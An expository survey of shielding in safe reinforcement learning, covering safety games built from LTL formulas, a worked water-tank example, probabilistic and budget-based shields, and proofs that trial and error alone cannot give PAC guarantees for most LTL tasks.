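An agent that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions unless something stops it. The permissive strategies of Wen, Ehlers and Topcu can prevent this, but computing them requires a model of the whole environment. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the technique does not work with function approximation, such as the neural networks that large problems need. They instead propose a shield, which requires only a safety abstraction. The designer computes the shield before training and places it between the agent and the environment. The shield works with almost any learning algorithm because it depends only on the agent's observations and actions.

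### From a safety formula to a shield

The construction starts with a safety automaton, which reads a run's labels and actions one step at a time and moves to an error state as soon as the run violates the formula. A run is safe if it never reaches the error state. Every LTL safety formula has such an automaton because every violation occurs within a finite prefix of the run.

The designer writes the safety abstraction as another automaton over labels and actions. It records which labels could come next, without probabilities, and one of its states may stand for infinitely many states of the real environment. It must be conformant, which here means it allows every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce.

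Together, the two automata define a two-player safety game. A game state consists of one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks any label that the abstraction allows, the system picks an action, and both automata move. The system wins if the safety automaton never reaches its error state.

From some game states, the environment can force the system into the error state. To find them, the algorithm marks the error state as dangerous, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into a dangerous one, until there are none left to add. According to Könighofer and colleagues, this takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the system can stay safe forever.

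In game state g, after label l, the shield allows action a exactly if the resulting state δ(g, l, a) is in W. At least one action always passes this test, so the agent never gets stuck. The rule also makes the shield act early. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall.

### A water tank with a slow valve

Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in, and when it is closed, none do. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody has written down, so the agent has to learn which levels are cheap. Meanwhile the tank must neither run dry nor overflow:

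G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps, which makes three seconds in all. The third line is the same rule for opening.

The safety automaton needs six states besides the error state to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two, or at least three. It classes any level below 1 litre or above 99 as unsafe. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water. In it, the level falls by 0 to 1 litre per second when the valve is closed and rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when it is open. The game has 602 states, made up of the 600 combinations of automaton and abstraction states, one state for errors, and one for behavior that the abstraction rules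 out.

Suppose the valve has been open for a while and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. Closing it would stop the inflow for three seconds, and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time and end up below 1. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve until the level reaches 4. If the valve is already closed, the shield forces it open once the level drops below 2, because one more closed second could take it below 1. The level then cannot fall, because the inflow at least matches the outflow.

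When the tank is nearly full, opening the valve is dangerous. The valve must stay open for three seconds, which adds 6 litres at 2 litres per second with no outflow. Starting from above 93 litres, the level could pass 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve there. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open until the level is about 97 litres, because it can close at the next step. Apart from these limits and the three-second rule, the agent can choose any action.

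With a 7-litre tank, no shield would exist. The safe levels would run from 1 to 6 litres, and opening the valve once could add 6 litres to a tank already holding at least 1, taking it above the safe range. The valve cannot stay closed forever either, so the winning region would be empty.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking that action would leave a positive probability of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Their proof constructs such an environment by giving equal probability to every move that the abstraction allows. No shield could safely allow more actions using the abstraction alone, but some of the actions it forbids may be safe in the real tank. For example, if the true inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94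 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both use the same winning region.

With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect learns in a product MDP of the environment and the shield, with the unsafe actions removed. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one if the agent can observe the shield's state. The agent needs that state in the water tank, because whether the shield allows "close" at 50 litres depends on how long the valve has been open. It does not need the shield's state if the formula only rules out certain labels and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction.

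For a post-posed shield, the same argument also requires the shield to choose replacement actions by a rule that stays fixed throughout training. Otherwise, the agent faces an environment that keeps changing. The designer must also decide what the agent should learn about the action it originally chose. That action can receive either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions forever, since the shield replaces them with safe ones. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

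Replacing the agent's choice can also slow learning. To reduce this, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. But correction works with any algorithm and even with a finished policy, whereas a list of safe actions requires an algorithm that accepts one, such as the masked versions of several common algorithms.

The evidence on penalties is mixed, probably because their effect depends on the task. In one of the grid experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of enforcing safe actions, using five learning algorithms on two control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average, and a penalty for each intervention improved training.

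An agent can converge without finding the best safe policy, because the shield, or safety filter, may have ruled that policy out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this does not happen if the filter is perfect, meaning that it replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. This is because such a filter, like the maximally permissive strategies of Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, excludes no safe policy. The theorem assumes that training starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change.

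A shield built on a coarse abstraction is not perfect in this sense. If the cheapest way to run the tank involved opening the valve at 94 litres, the agent could never learn it.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that has to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. The car has more than 40 continuous observation dimensions, and computing a perfect filter exactly is impractical beyond six state dimensions. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard algorithms had without a filter. The other filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs per task, and the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered algorithms.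 Its predictions were correct because it used the same simulator that the car drove in.

### Experiments with classical shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on small simulated tasks. The last row of the table comes from the published version of their paper.

| Task | The shield prevents | Time to build | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | crashes; more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
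| 15-by-9 grid | crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Car on a 480-by-480-pixel track | crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | running out of oxygen; surfacing too early | – | no violations, same score |
| Water tank | as above | under 1 s | same optimum, reached sooner |
| Pacman on an 18-by-5 grid | collisions with a ghost | under 7 s | clears the maze from the first episode |

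Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, and its driving agent uses a neural network. The shield receives only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall, which shows how little a shield may need to observe.

All of these results depend on a reliable source of safety information. In Seaquest, the agent learns from images of the screen, but the shield reads the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's emulator. In the grid worlds, the abstraction is exact. The experiments show that a shield with a correct model prevents violations and usually speeds up learning, but not how hard it is to get such a model.

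### How much of a model a shield needs

Alshiekh and colleagues write that planning ahead does not require complete knowledge of the environment. This is true of probabilities and of anything unrelated to safety. The tank's shield does not use how often the outflow is high or what the heater costs to run. But it relies on the inflow staying between 1 and 2 litres per second and the outflow never exceeding 1. Krasowski and colleagues consider hard guarantees unachievable for systems that lack a conformant model.

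Suppose a pressure surge raises the inflow to 2.5 litres per second. The shield permits the agent to open the valve at 92.9 litres. Three seconds later, the level can reach 100.4 litres, which exceeds the tank's capacity of 100 litres.

The correctness proof excludes this case by counting the game as won by the system, and so by the shield, if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. Without this convention, the environment could win any game with an impossible move, such as filling the tank in an instant, and no shield would exist. But the convention also means that the guarantee lapses in exactly those runs where the model turns out to be wrong.

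The convention also means that the shield allows every action after such a breach, because the system has already won and every action keeps it in the winning region. Suppose the surge lifts the level from 50.6 to 53.1 litres in one second. The abstraction does not allow a jump from the fifty-first litre to the fifty-fourth, so the game enters the state that records a breach and never leaves it. From then on, the shield as constructed would let the agent empty the tank.

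A designer could use the same event as an alarm, since it proves that the abstraction is wrong. For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. A similar fallback would be sensible after a breach, although the proof would not cover it. Some breaches would not trigger the alarm, however. If the surge lifts the level from 50.1 to 52.6, the alarm stays off because the abstraction allows that jump.

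Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a model is the main drawback of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without some model there is no way to tell which actions are safe in which states. They also consider the effort of building an abstraction worthwhile because it makes learning safe and often faster. The first argument seems right where safety must hold from the first action. The second depends on how much effort is involved, and the few seconds in the table measure only computing time. An engineer can read a tank's flow limits off a data sheet, but for a drone in a city, finding limits that the wind never exceeds is most of the problem. Limits loose enough to be certain may also leave the drone with no safe action, which is one reason for shields that tolerate some risk.

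### Caution that shrinks with experience

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) let the agent explore only within a "safe padding", the set of states and actions it currently estimates to be safe. This set grows as the agent gathers experience. They compare the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands again, and hovers a little longer each time. Their method does not use a conservative abstraction.

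The method combines two learners. An optimistic one uses Q-learning to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL task. A pessimistic one restricts the actions that the optimistic learner may choose from. In each state s it proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the labels of all states within a fixed number of moves, the observation radius.
2. For each nearby safe state x, it estimates u(x), the probability of staying safe for H more steps if the agent were to choose the worst possible actions.
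3. It computes the risk of each action a as U(s, a) = 1 − Σ P(s, a, s′) · u(s′), using the agent's current estimate of the transition function P.
4. It rules out every action whose risk reaches a threshold, the "critical probability", and sorts the others by risk.

On the first visit to a state, the agent may take only the least risky action, and H equals the observation radius. As visits accumulate, more of the sorted actions become available and H shrinks towards 1. The agent also counts where its actions lead and uses the counts to update P. Eventually the pessimistic learner rules out only the actions whose risk is above the threshold.

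This approach requires less prior knowledge than a shield does, but the agent still needs correct labels for its surroundings and an initial, possibly inaccurate, belief about the effects of its own actions. Someone also has to choose the threshold and the observation radius without knowing the environment.

In the first experiment, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid has to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. Each move succeeds with probability 0.85 and otherwise takes the robot to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. The robot initially believes that its moves always succeed. In the second experiment, Pacman has to collect two tokens while avoiding four ghosts, in a game with more than 80,000 states. The table shows how training episodes ended.

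| Task | Episodes | Unsafe, without padding | Unsafe, with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

The padding also shortened training on the grid from 500 episodes to 170. The reductions in failure rates are large, but the rates are observed, not guaranteed. In Pacman, the ghosts still caught the agent about 2,150 times while it learned, a rate of 10.77%. The shielded Pacman agent of Alshiekh and colleagues cleared its maze from the start, but it had a smaller maze, a single ghost and a model of how the ghost could move.

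Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the learner converges to a policy that satisfies the task with the highest probability, but they do not bound the number of violations during learning. On the slippery grid, the pessimistic learner ruled out an action only if its estimated risk was at least 82%. They chose this threshold for illustration and advise more conservative settings where the environment is unknown. However, a strict threshold can change the final policy when the best route is risky.

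The short lookahead is another weakness. Once H has shrunk to 1, the risk estimate covers only an action and the step after it. In the water tank, opening the valve at 94 litres would pass this test, since the level can be at most 98 after two seconds. But the valve must stay open for a third second, which could bring the level to 100. A shield would have forbidden opening the valve, because the safety game accounts for all future steps.

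### Models generated from simulators

If a shield needs a model, a program may be able to build it. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for systems with continuous states, such as a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air. The tool divides the states into a grid of cells, runs simulations from several points in each cell, and records which cells they reach. It then solves a safety game on the cells. For the ball, it needed 218 seconds and 1.43 million cells, which a further algorithm merged into 2,972 larger regions. For a simplified water tank, it needed a tenth of a second and 168 cells.

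Simulation finds only some of the possible transitions, but a guarantee must cover all of them. If a cell has nine starting points and 20 simulations are run from each, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has an 84% chance of never appearing in the 180 simulations, and the safety game would then leave it out. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can miss rare behavior, so they test the finished shields statistically. An agent trained under the ball's shield had no failures in 10,000 simulated runs of two minutes each, so with 99% confidence its failure probability per run is at most 0.00053. This is strong evidence of safety, but it is weaker than the certainty that a safety game normally provides.

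Translating the simulator's rules directly into a formal model avoids the sampling problem. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. One command turns an environment into a model, and their library TempestPy computes a shield from the model and connects it to standard learning software. Because the model comes from the same definition as the environment, the two agree by construction. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. An agent with a shield that tolerated no risk soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary, while an unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

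For other environments, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to a model state. Pranger and Könighofer call this a formidable challenge and plan automatic translations for more simulators, including one for robotics. Nine years earlier, Könighofer and the other inventors of shielded learning had judged the effort worthwhile. TempestPy also currently has to list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems.

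Automatic translation solves the modelling problem when the simulator is the environment, as in a computer game. Translating a drone simulator would also give an exact model of the simulator, including whatever wind its programmers had added. To extend the guarantee to a real drone, someone would still have to show that the simulated wind can behave in every way the wind over the city can. Methods that learn the model from data, or allow for uncertainty in it as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do, replace that requirement with other assumptions.

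## Can a shield allow some risk and still keep to a limit?

A shield that allows no risk has to block every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. It would keep the delivery drone out of cell 4A because of the wind. If it had to rule out every cell on the route, the winning region would be empty and the drone could never take off. An operator might instead accept a small risk, such as a crash on at most one flight in a thousand. The shield would then have to let some risky actions through while keeping the total risk within that limit.

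### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, propose the δ-shield. Let v(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible for the rest of the run. Let v\*(s) be the lowest of these values among the actions available in s. The shield allows a if

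δ · v(s, a) ≤ v\*(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 everything passes. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck, even where every action is dangerous. But the test is relative. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows a risk of 0.6. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, for every δ above 0.

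Jansen and colleagues tried this on Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts learned from observed play and a shield that looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training episodes against one ghost, the agent won 84% of its games with the shield and 4% without it. Against three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it, and against four it never won, because ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from encircling it. A longer horizon might not have helped, since errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. The largest shield took about six hours to compute. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this computation by calculating the risks while the agent is on its way to its next decision, and only for states it could soon reach.

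### Small risks add up

The δ-shield improved the win rate but does not keep the risk below any limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example, which can be pictured as a three-stage drone flight. In each of the first two stages, the drone can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut that ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The third stage has only one route, also with a crash probability of 0.1. The limit for the whole flight is 0.2.

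| Shortcuts taken | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| one | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| both | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

The drone may therefore take either shortcut but not both. When the δ-shield evaluates the first shortcut, it assumes the drone will fly as safely as possible afterwards, so it compares 0.19 with 0.1. It makes the same comparison at the second stage. Every δ up to 0.526 allows both shortcuts and every higher δ blocks both, so no setting allows exactly one. With ten such stages before the last one, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow all ten shortcuts, and the crash probability would be 0.69.

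Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the formula with high probability. They also describe a stricter shield, which would assume the worst about all later choices and allow only actions whose risk stays below a fixed threshold even then. That would give a guarantee, but it might leave the agent with no allowed actions.

In the three-stage flight, a shield with a memory could keep to the limit by blocking the second shortcut whenever the drone had taken the first. In general, though, remembering the past does not solve the problem.

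### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield makes every policy safe and does not change policies that were already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP where no shield has both properties.

In their example, chance sends the agent to a left or a right branch, with probability 0.5 each. On either branch, the agent can choose a harmless action or a harmful one that always causes a violation. The limit on the probability of a violation is 0.5. A policy that chooses the harmful action on only one branch, whether left or right, has a violation probability of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it on both has a violation probability of 1.

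Any shield that enforces the limit here must interfere with an acceptable policy. Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the acceptable policy that does harm only on the left. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the harmful action on the right, because otherwise an agent could do harm on both branches. But that interferes with the acceptable policy that does harm only on the right.

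The limit applies to the whole tree of possible runs, which branches wherever chance intervenes, but the shield observes only one path through it. Whether a harmful action is acceptable on one branch depends on what the agent would have done on the others, which the shield cannot determine from the run so far. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because a policy is then safe only if every path is safe, so the shield can check each path separately.

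### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

A shield can still work with an assumption about the paths it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all those paths, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the opposite.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. Each choice adds

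(probability of the path so far) × (increase in the lowest achievable violation probability)

to the total. The shield allows choices as long as the total is at most the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start, which for the three-stage flight is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.09 and passes. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it, as it should. At the fork, however, the harmful action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on whichever branch the agent reaches, and the allowance is 0.5. The shield allows it on both branches, and the violation probability is 1.

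The pessimistic shield starts from the worst policy's risk and subtracts the risk the agent has avoided so far. The worst flight has a crash probability of 0.271, so the agent must first reduce this by 0.071 to reach the limit of 0.2. Taking the first detour reduces it by 0.081, and the shield then allows the second shortcut. Tossing a fair coin between the first shortcut and the first detour reduces it by only 0.0405, so this shield blocks the coin toss, whereas the optimistic one allows it. The pessimistic shield never lets the agent exceed the limit, but it also blocks a drone that chooses the first shortcut outright, even though a flight with only that shortcut is safe. At the fork, it blocks the harmful action on both branches.

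The optimistic and pessimistic shields each keep one of the two classical properties and a weak form of the other. The optimistic shield allows every safe policy, and it intervenes once no safe policy could have made the choices seen so far. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it intervenes only while some unsafe policy could have made those choices. The δ-shield guarantees neither weak form.

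### Choosing a branch in advance

Heck and colleagues call a shield between these extremes saturated if it is safe but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows it on the left with probability up to 0.3 and on the right with probability up to 0.7, for a total of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None of the three is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to decide which safe policies to give up.

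A saturated shield always exists, but for models with loops the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no recipe. Heck and colleagues instead build shields that approach saturation step by step:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice that the agent made or proposed, together with the history that led to it, for example from a log file.
3. Compute the violation probability of the worst policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed this choice.
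4. Keep the addition if that probability is within the limit, and go on to the next choice.

The order of additions matters because a useless early one can use up risk that a better one would have needed. The method can also run while the agent is operating, but it must update the shield only between episodes, since updates within an episode would break the guarantee. If it updated mid-episode at the fork, it would add the harmful action on the left in episodes that went left and on the right in episodes that went right, starting from the same safe shield each time. Every shield would be safe, but the agent would do harm on both branches.

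Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, the larger with about 87,000 states. The table shows results for an agent trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the violation probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. Each model has a policy with no risk, so the original δ-shield behaved exactly like a classical shield. The table therefore uses a variant that adds a fixed margin to the lowest risk.

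| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | δ-shield, additive | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% |
| Small drone task | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.001; 21% | 0.049; 25% | 0.050; 26% |
| Small drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
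| Large drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

The additive δ-shield tends to block almost everything or almost nothing. It did better than the new shields in the large drone task, but its construction doesn't guarantee this, and it exceeded the limit in two other rows. The new shields make the most difference when the limit is loose. With a limit of 0.05 on the small drone task, they allow only 5 percentage points more than a classical shield.

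The optimistic shield did badly with agents that act at random. In the large drone task, with a limit of 0.01, it let such an agent crash with probability 0.785. This happened because a random agent spreads its runs over very many paths, each with a tiny probability, so the risk the shield counts on any one path is also tiny. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what a classical shield allows.

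Each shield built from a log used a million steps of the agent's behavior, although most were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. Shields that ignored the history were often much more restrictive than those with memory. On the small drone task with a limit of 0.2, the shield without memory allowed 24% of choices, compared with 66% for the one with memory.

### A budget that the agent divides

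The fork is only a problem because the shield does not know the agent's plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent declare them. Each state comes with a violation budget q, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there on. At the start, q equals the limit p. With every action a, the agent also names a budget b(s′) for each possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

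- Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new budgets is at most the current one.
- b(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability achievable from s′.

If the agent randomises between actions, the first condition applies to the average over them. The second condition ensures that the agent can always continue, because it never enters a state with less budget than the safest policy requires there. β must therefore be an upper bound. Ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound, so the paper uses a variant that computes both.

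Once a run has violated the formula, the risk is 1, so the budget must also be 1. The probability that a run has violated the formula by step n is therefore at most the expected budget at step n. The first condition keeps the expected budget from rising, so it stays at or below p. This safety guarantee holds for every policy that meets the conditions, including the poor ones at the start of training.

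In the three-stage flight, the drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it crashes with probability 0.1, and a crash uses a budget of 1. That leaves at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.111 for the second stage. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the drone cannot take it with certainty, but it can choose it at random with probability 0.12. If the drone takes the first detour instead, it keeps its budget of 0.2, which is enough for the second shortcut. No value of δ could express this rule, in which the choices allowed at the second stage depend on the choice made at the first.

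At the fork, the agent has a budget of 0.5 to divide between the branches before one is chosen at random. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and then do harm only on the left, or the reverse. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1, exceeding the budget.

In their 2026 follow-up on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every safe policy is admissible under a budget shield of this kind, whereas Heck and colleagues prove that no safe shield allows every safe policy. Both theorems are correct because they concern different kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues' shield receives only the history and the agent's current choice, and it "allows" a policy if it leaves that policy unchanged. The budget shield also receives the declared division of the budget among the next states. At the fork, the first kind of shield cannot distinguish the two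 acceptable policies until the agent reaches a branch, but the budget shield can check their different declarations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy is "admissible" if some valid declaration exists for it. One declaration that always works gives each next state the policy's own violation probability from that state.

That declaration requires knowing what the policy would do on every branch, which the shield in the impossibility proof does not know. An agent trained inside the shield can learn to divide its risk budget. A finished policy from another supplier, which outputs only actions, comes with no declaration, so the impossibility result still applies to it. If the shield uses a safety abstraction, the 2026 theorem also requires the abstract history to determine the real one, since otherwise a policy could base its risks on details that the shield cannot observe.

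Dividing the budget also gives the agent more to learn. In the 2025 experiments, the shielded agent usually converged slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly on two grids where it had to find a way around lava on the direct route. It still reached nearly the best possible reward on every grid task with a known maximum. Two standard algorithms that constrain expected cost learned to respect the limit but failed to optimise the reward in at least some of the tasks. The largest task, a Pac-Man game, had more than 100,000 states in its safety abstraction alone. *ProSh* (2025) applies a similar budget to expected discounted cost without a known model, but its guarantees are only approximate.

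### One in a thousand

The strictest limit in the 2025 experiments was a 0.001 probability of violation per episode, in a task where the agent manages a data buffer and must not use a fast transfer mode more than 20 times in 40 steps. Training lasted 25,000 steps, or 625 episodes. An agent with exactly the permitted risk would average about 0.6 violations during training, and an agent with twice that risk would have a 29% chance of none. Training without a violation is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets a limit this strict. The guarantee comes from the theorem, which assumes that the transition probabilities are exact.

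A budget shield is sensitive to errors in these probabilities because the agent can assign all its allowed risk to one unlikely event. Suppose a drone has a risk limit of 0.001, and the model contains a gust with probability 0.001. If the drone can otherwise fly without risk, it can assign a budget of 1 to the state after the gust and 0 to everything else. The shield then blocks nothing after the gust, even if a safe landing is available, so the drone will learn to fly recklessly there if doing so brings more reward.

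If the gust really occurs on 3 flights in 1,000, the crash probability can be 0.003, three times the limit, even though the model's gust probability was off by only 0.002. Even 1,000 recorded flights would not reliably reveal the error, because there is a 20% chance that they contain at most one such gust, which would suggest a rate of 0.001 or less. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built budget shields from estimated probabilities and treated the estimates as exact, the agents frequently exceeded the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, often while earning high rewards.

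## Why can trial and error alone not give the same guarantee?

If a shield built from estimated probabilities exceeds its risk limit, a designer can collect more data, but Yang and colleagues prove that for most LTL formulas, no number of samples set in advance is sure to be enough. Designers can calculate such a number for discounted rewards.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns the policy that the agent ends up with, and it holds even if the agent can return to the start at any time or sample the outcome of any action in any state. Avoiding harm during training is a separate, simpler problem. Suppose a drone has two unfamiliar actions, one of which makes it crash, and nothing indicates which. Whatever rule it uses to choose, in one of the two possible arrangements it will crash on the first try with probability at least one half. Training in a simulator solves this problem, but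 the theorem still applies.

### What a PAC guarantee requires

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for a formula sets a number of samples N before learning starts, where a sample is one observed transition. After N samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must have a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions.

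There is a theorem that an LTL formula has a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee in every finite environment if and only if the formula is finitary. This excludes G ¬c, F a, a U b and G F a, as well as all 55 patterns in Spot's documentation.

### Two environments that look the same

A drone starts in a headwind that nearly always holds it in place. In the first environment, "left" takes it to the delivery point with probability p, and "right" takes it to the forbidden cell C with probability p. Otherwise it stays in place. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles. Once the drone reaches the delivery point or C, it cannot leave. The task is F a, where a holds only at the delivery point. In both environments, the best policy repeats the correct action until the drone reaches the delivery point, so it succeeds with probability one for any p > 0.

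The argument has four steps:

1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. Both actions move the drone with the same probability, and an action that leads to the delivery point in one environment leads to C in the other. So if ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
2. If every sampled action has left the drone at the start, the samples are equally likely in both environments. The learner's policy is then near-optimal in at most one of them, so in at least one environment its chance of success is no better than one half.
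3. The probability that N samples reveal nothing is at least (1 − p)^N. In that environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.
4. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, so (1 − p)^N ≤ 2δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative, gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p = 0.000001.

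If the designer knew p, the only difficulty would be collecting that many samples. But p is unknown, and every N is too small for some p. Suppose the designer takes ten million samples and p is one in a hundred million. The samples then have a 90% chance of not distinguishing the two environments, so in one of them the learner fails at least 45% of the time. A long series of uneventful samples suggests that p is small, but not how small. The argument doesn't apply if a lower bound on p is known.

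The theorem does not rule out learning in a particular environment. Since p is positive, the drone will eventually move if it keeps trying, and one move reveals which action is correct. But the drone can infer this only if it knows it is in one of these two environments. In an unrestricted environment, there might be another rare transition that it has not yet seen.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they make late events unimportant. Suppose arrival earns a reward of 1, discounted by γ = 0.99 per step. If p is one in a million, even the best policy has an expected return of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong action barely lowers the return. A deadline of, say, 30 steps has the same effect, since the drone could hardly ever arrive in time. Under F a, however, an arrival after a million steps counts as much as an arrival after one step.

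### From one formula to all the others

The same two environments also rule out a PAC guarantee for G ¬c. Either action will eventually move the drone from the start, so it avoids C exactly when it reaches the delivery point. Each policy therefore satisfies G ¬c with the same probability as F a.

For other formulas, Yang and colleagues use traces they call "uncommittable". However long such a trace has run, a different continuation could still change whether it satisfies the formula. For G ¬c, a trace on which c never holds is uncommittable, because c could still become true at any step. Likewise, a trace on which a never holds is uncommittable for F a.

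Every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable trace that satisfies it. Otherwise, no run of the formula's automaton could pass from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one, so reaching an accepting cycle would ensure that the formula is satisfied, which would make it a guarantee formula. By the symmetrical argument, every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable trace that violates it. Finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes, so every other formula has at least one such trace. The proof then replaces the drone's start with a loop of states whose labels repeat the trace. One exit from the loop continues the trace and the other leads to the opposite outcome, so only one exit satisfies the formula. The learner must again find out which action leads to that exit, and the same bound on N applies.

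For finitary formulas, the proof includes a learning algorithm. The algorithm gives a reward of 1 in the product MDP when a run satisfies the formula, then applies a known PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length H. The sample bound includes a term that grows with H⁴ and the square of the number of product states, so learning can still require a very large number of samples.

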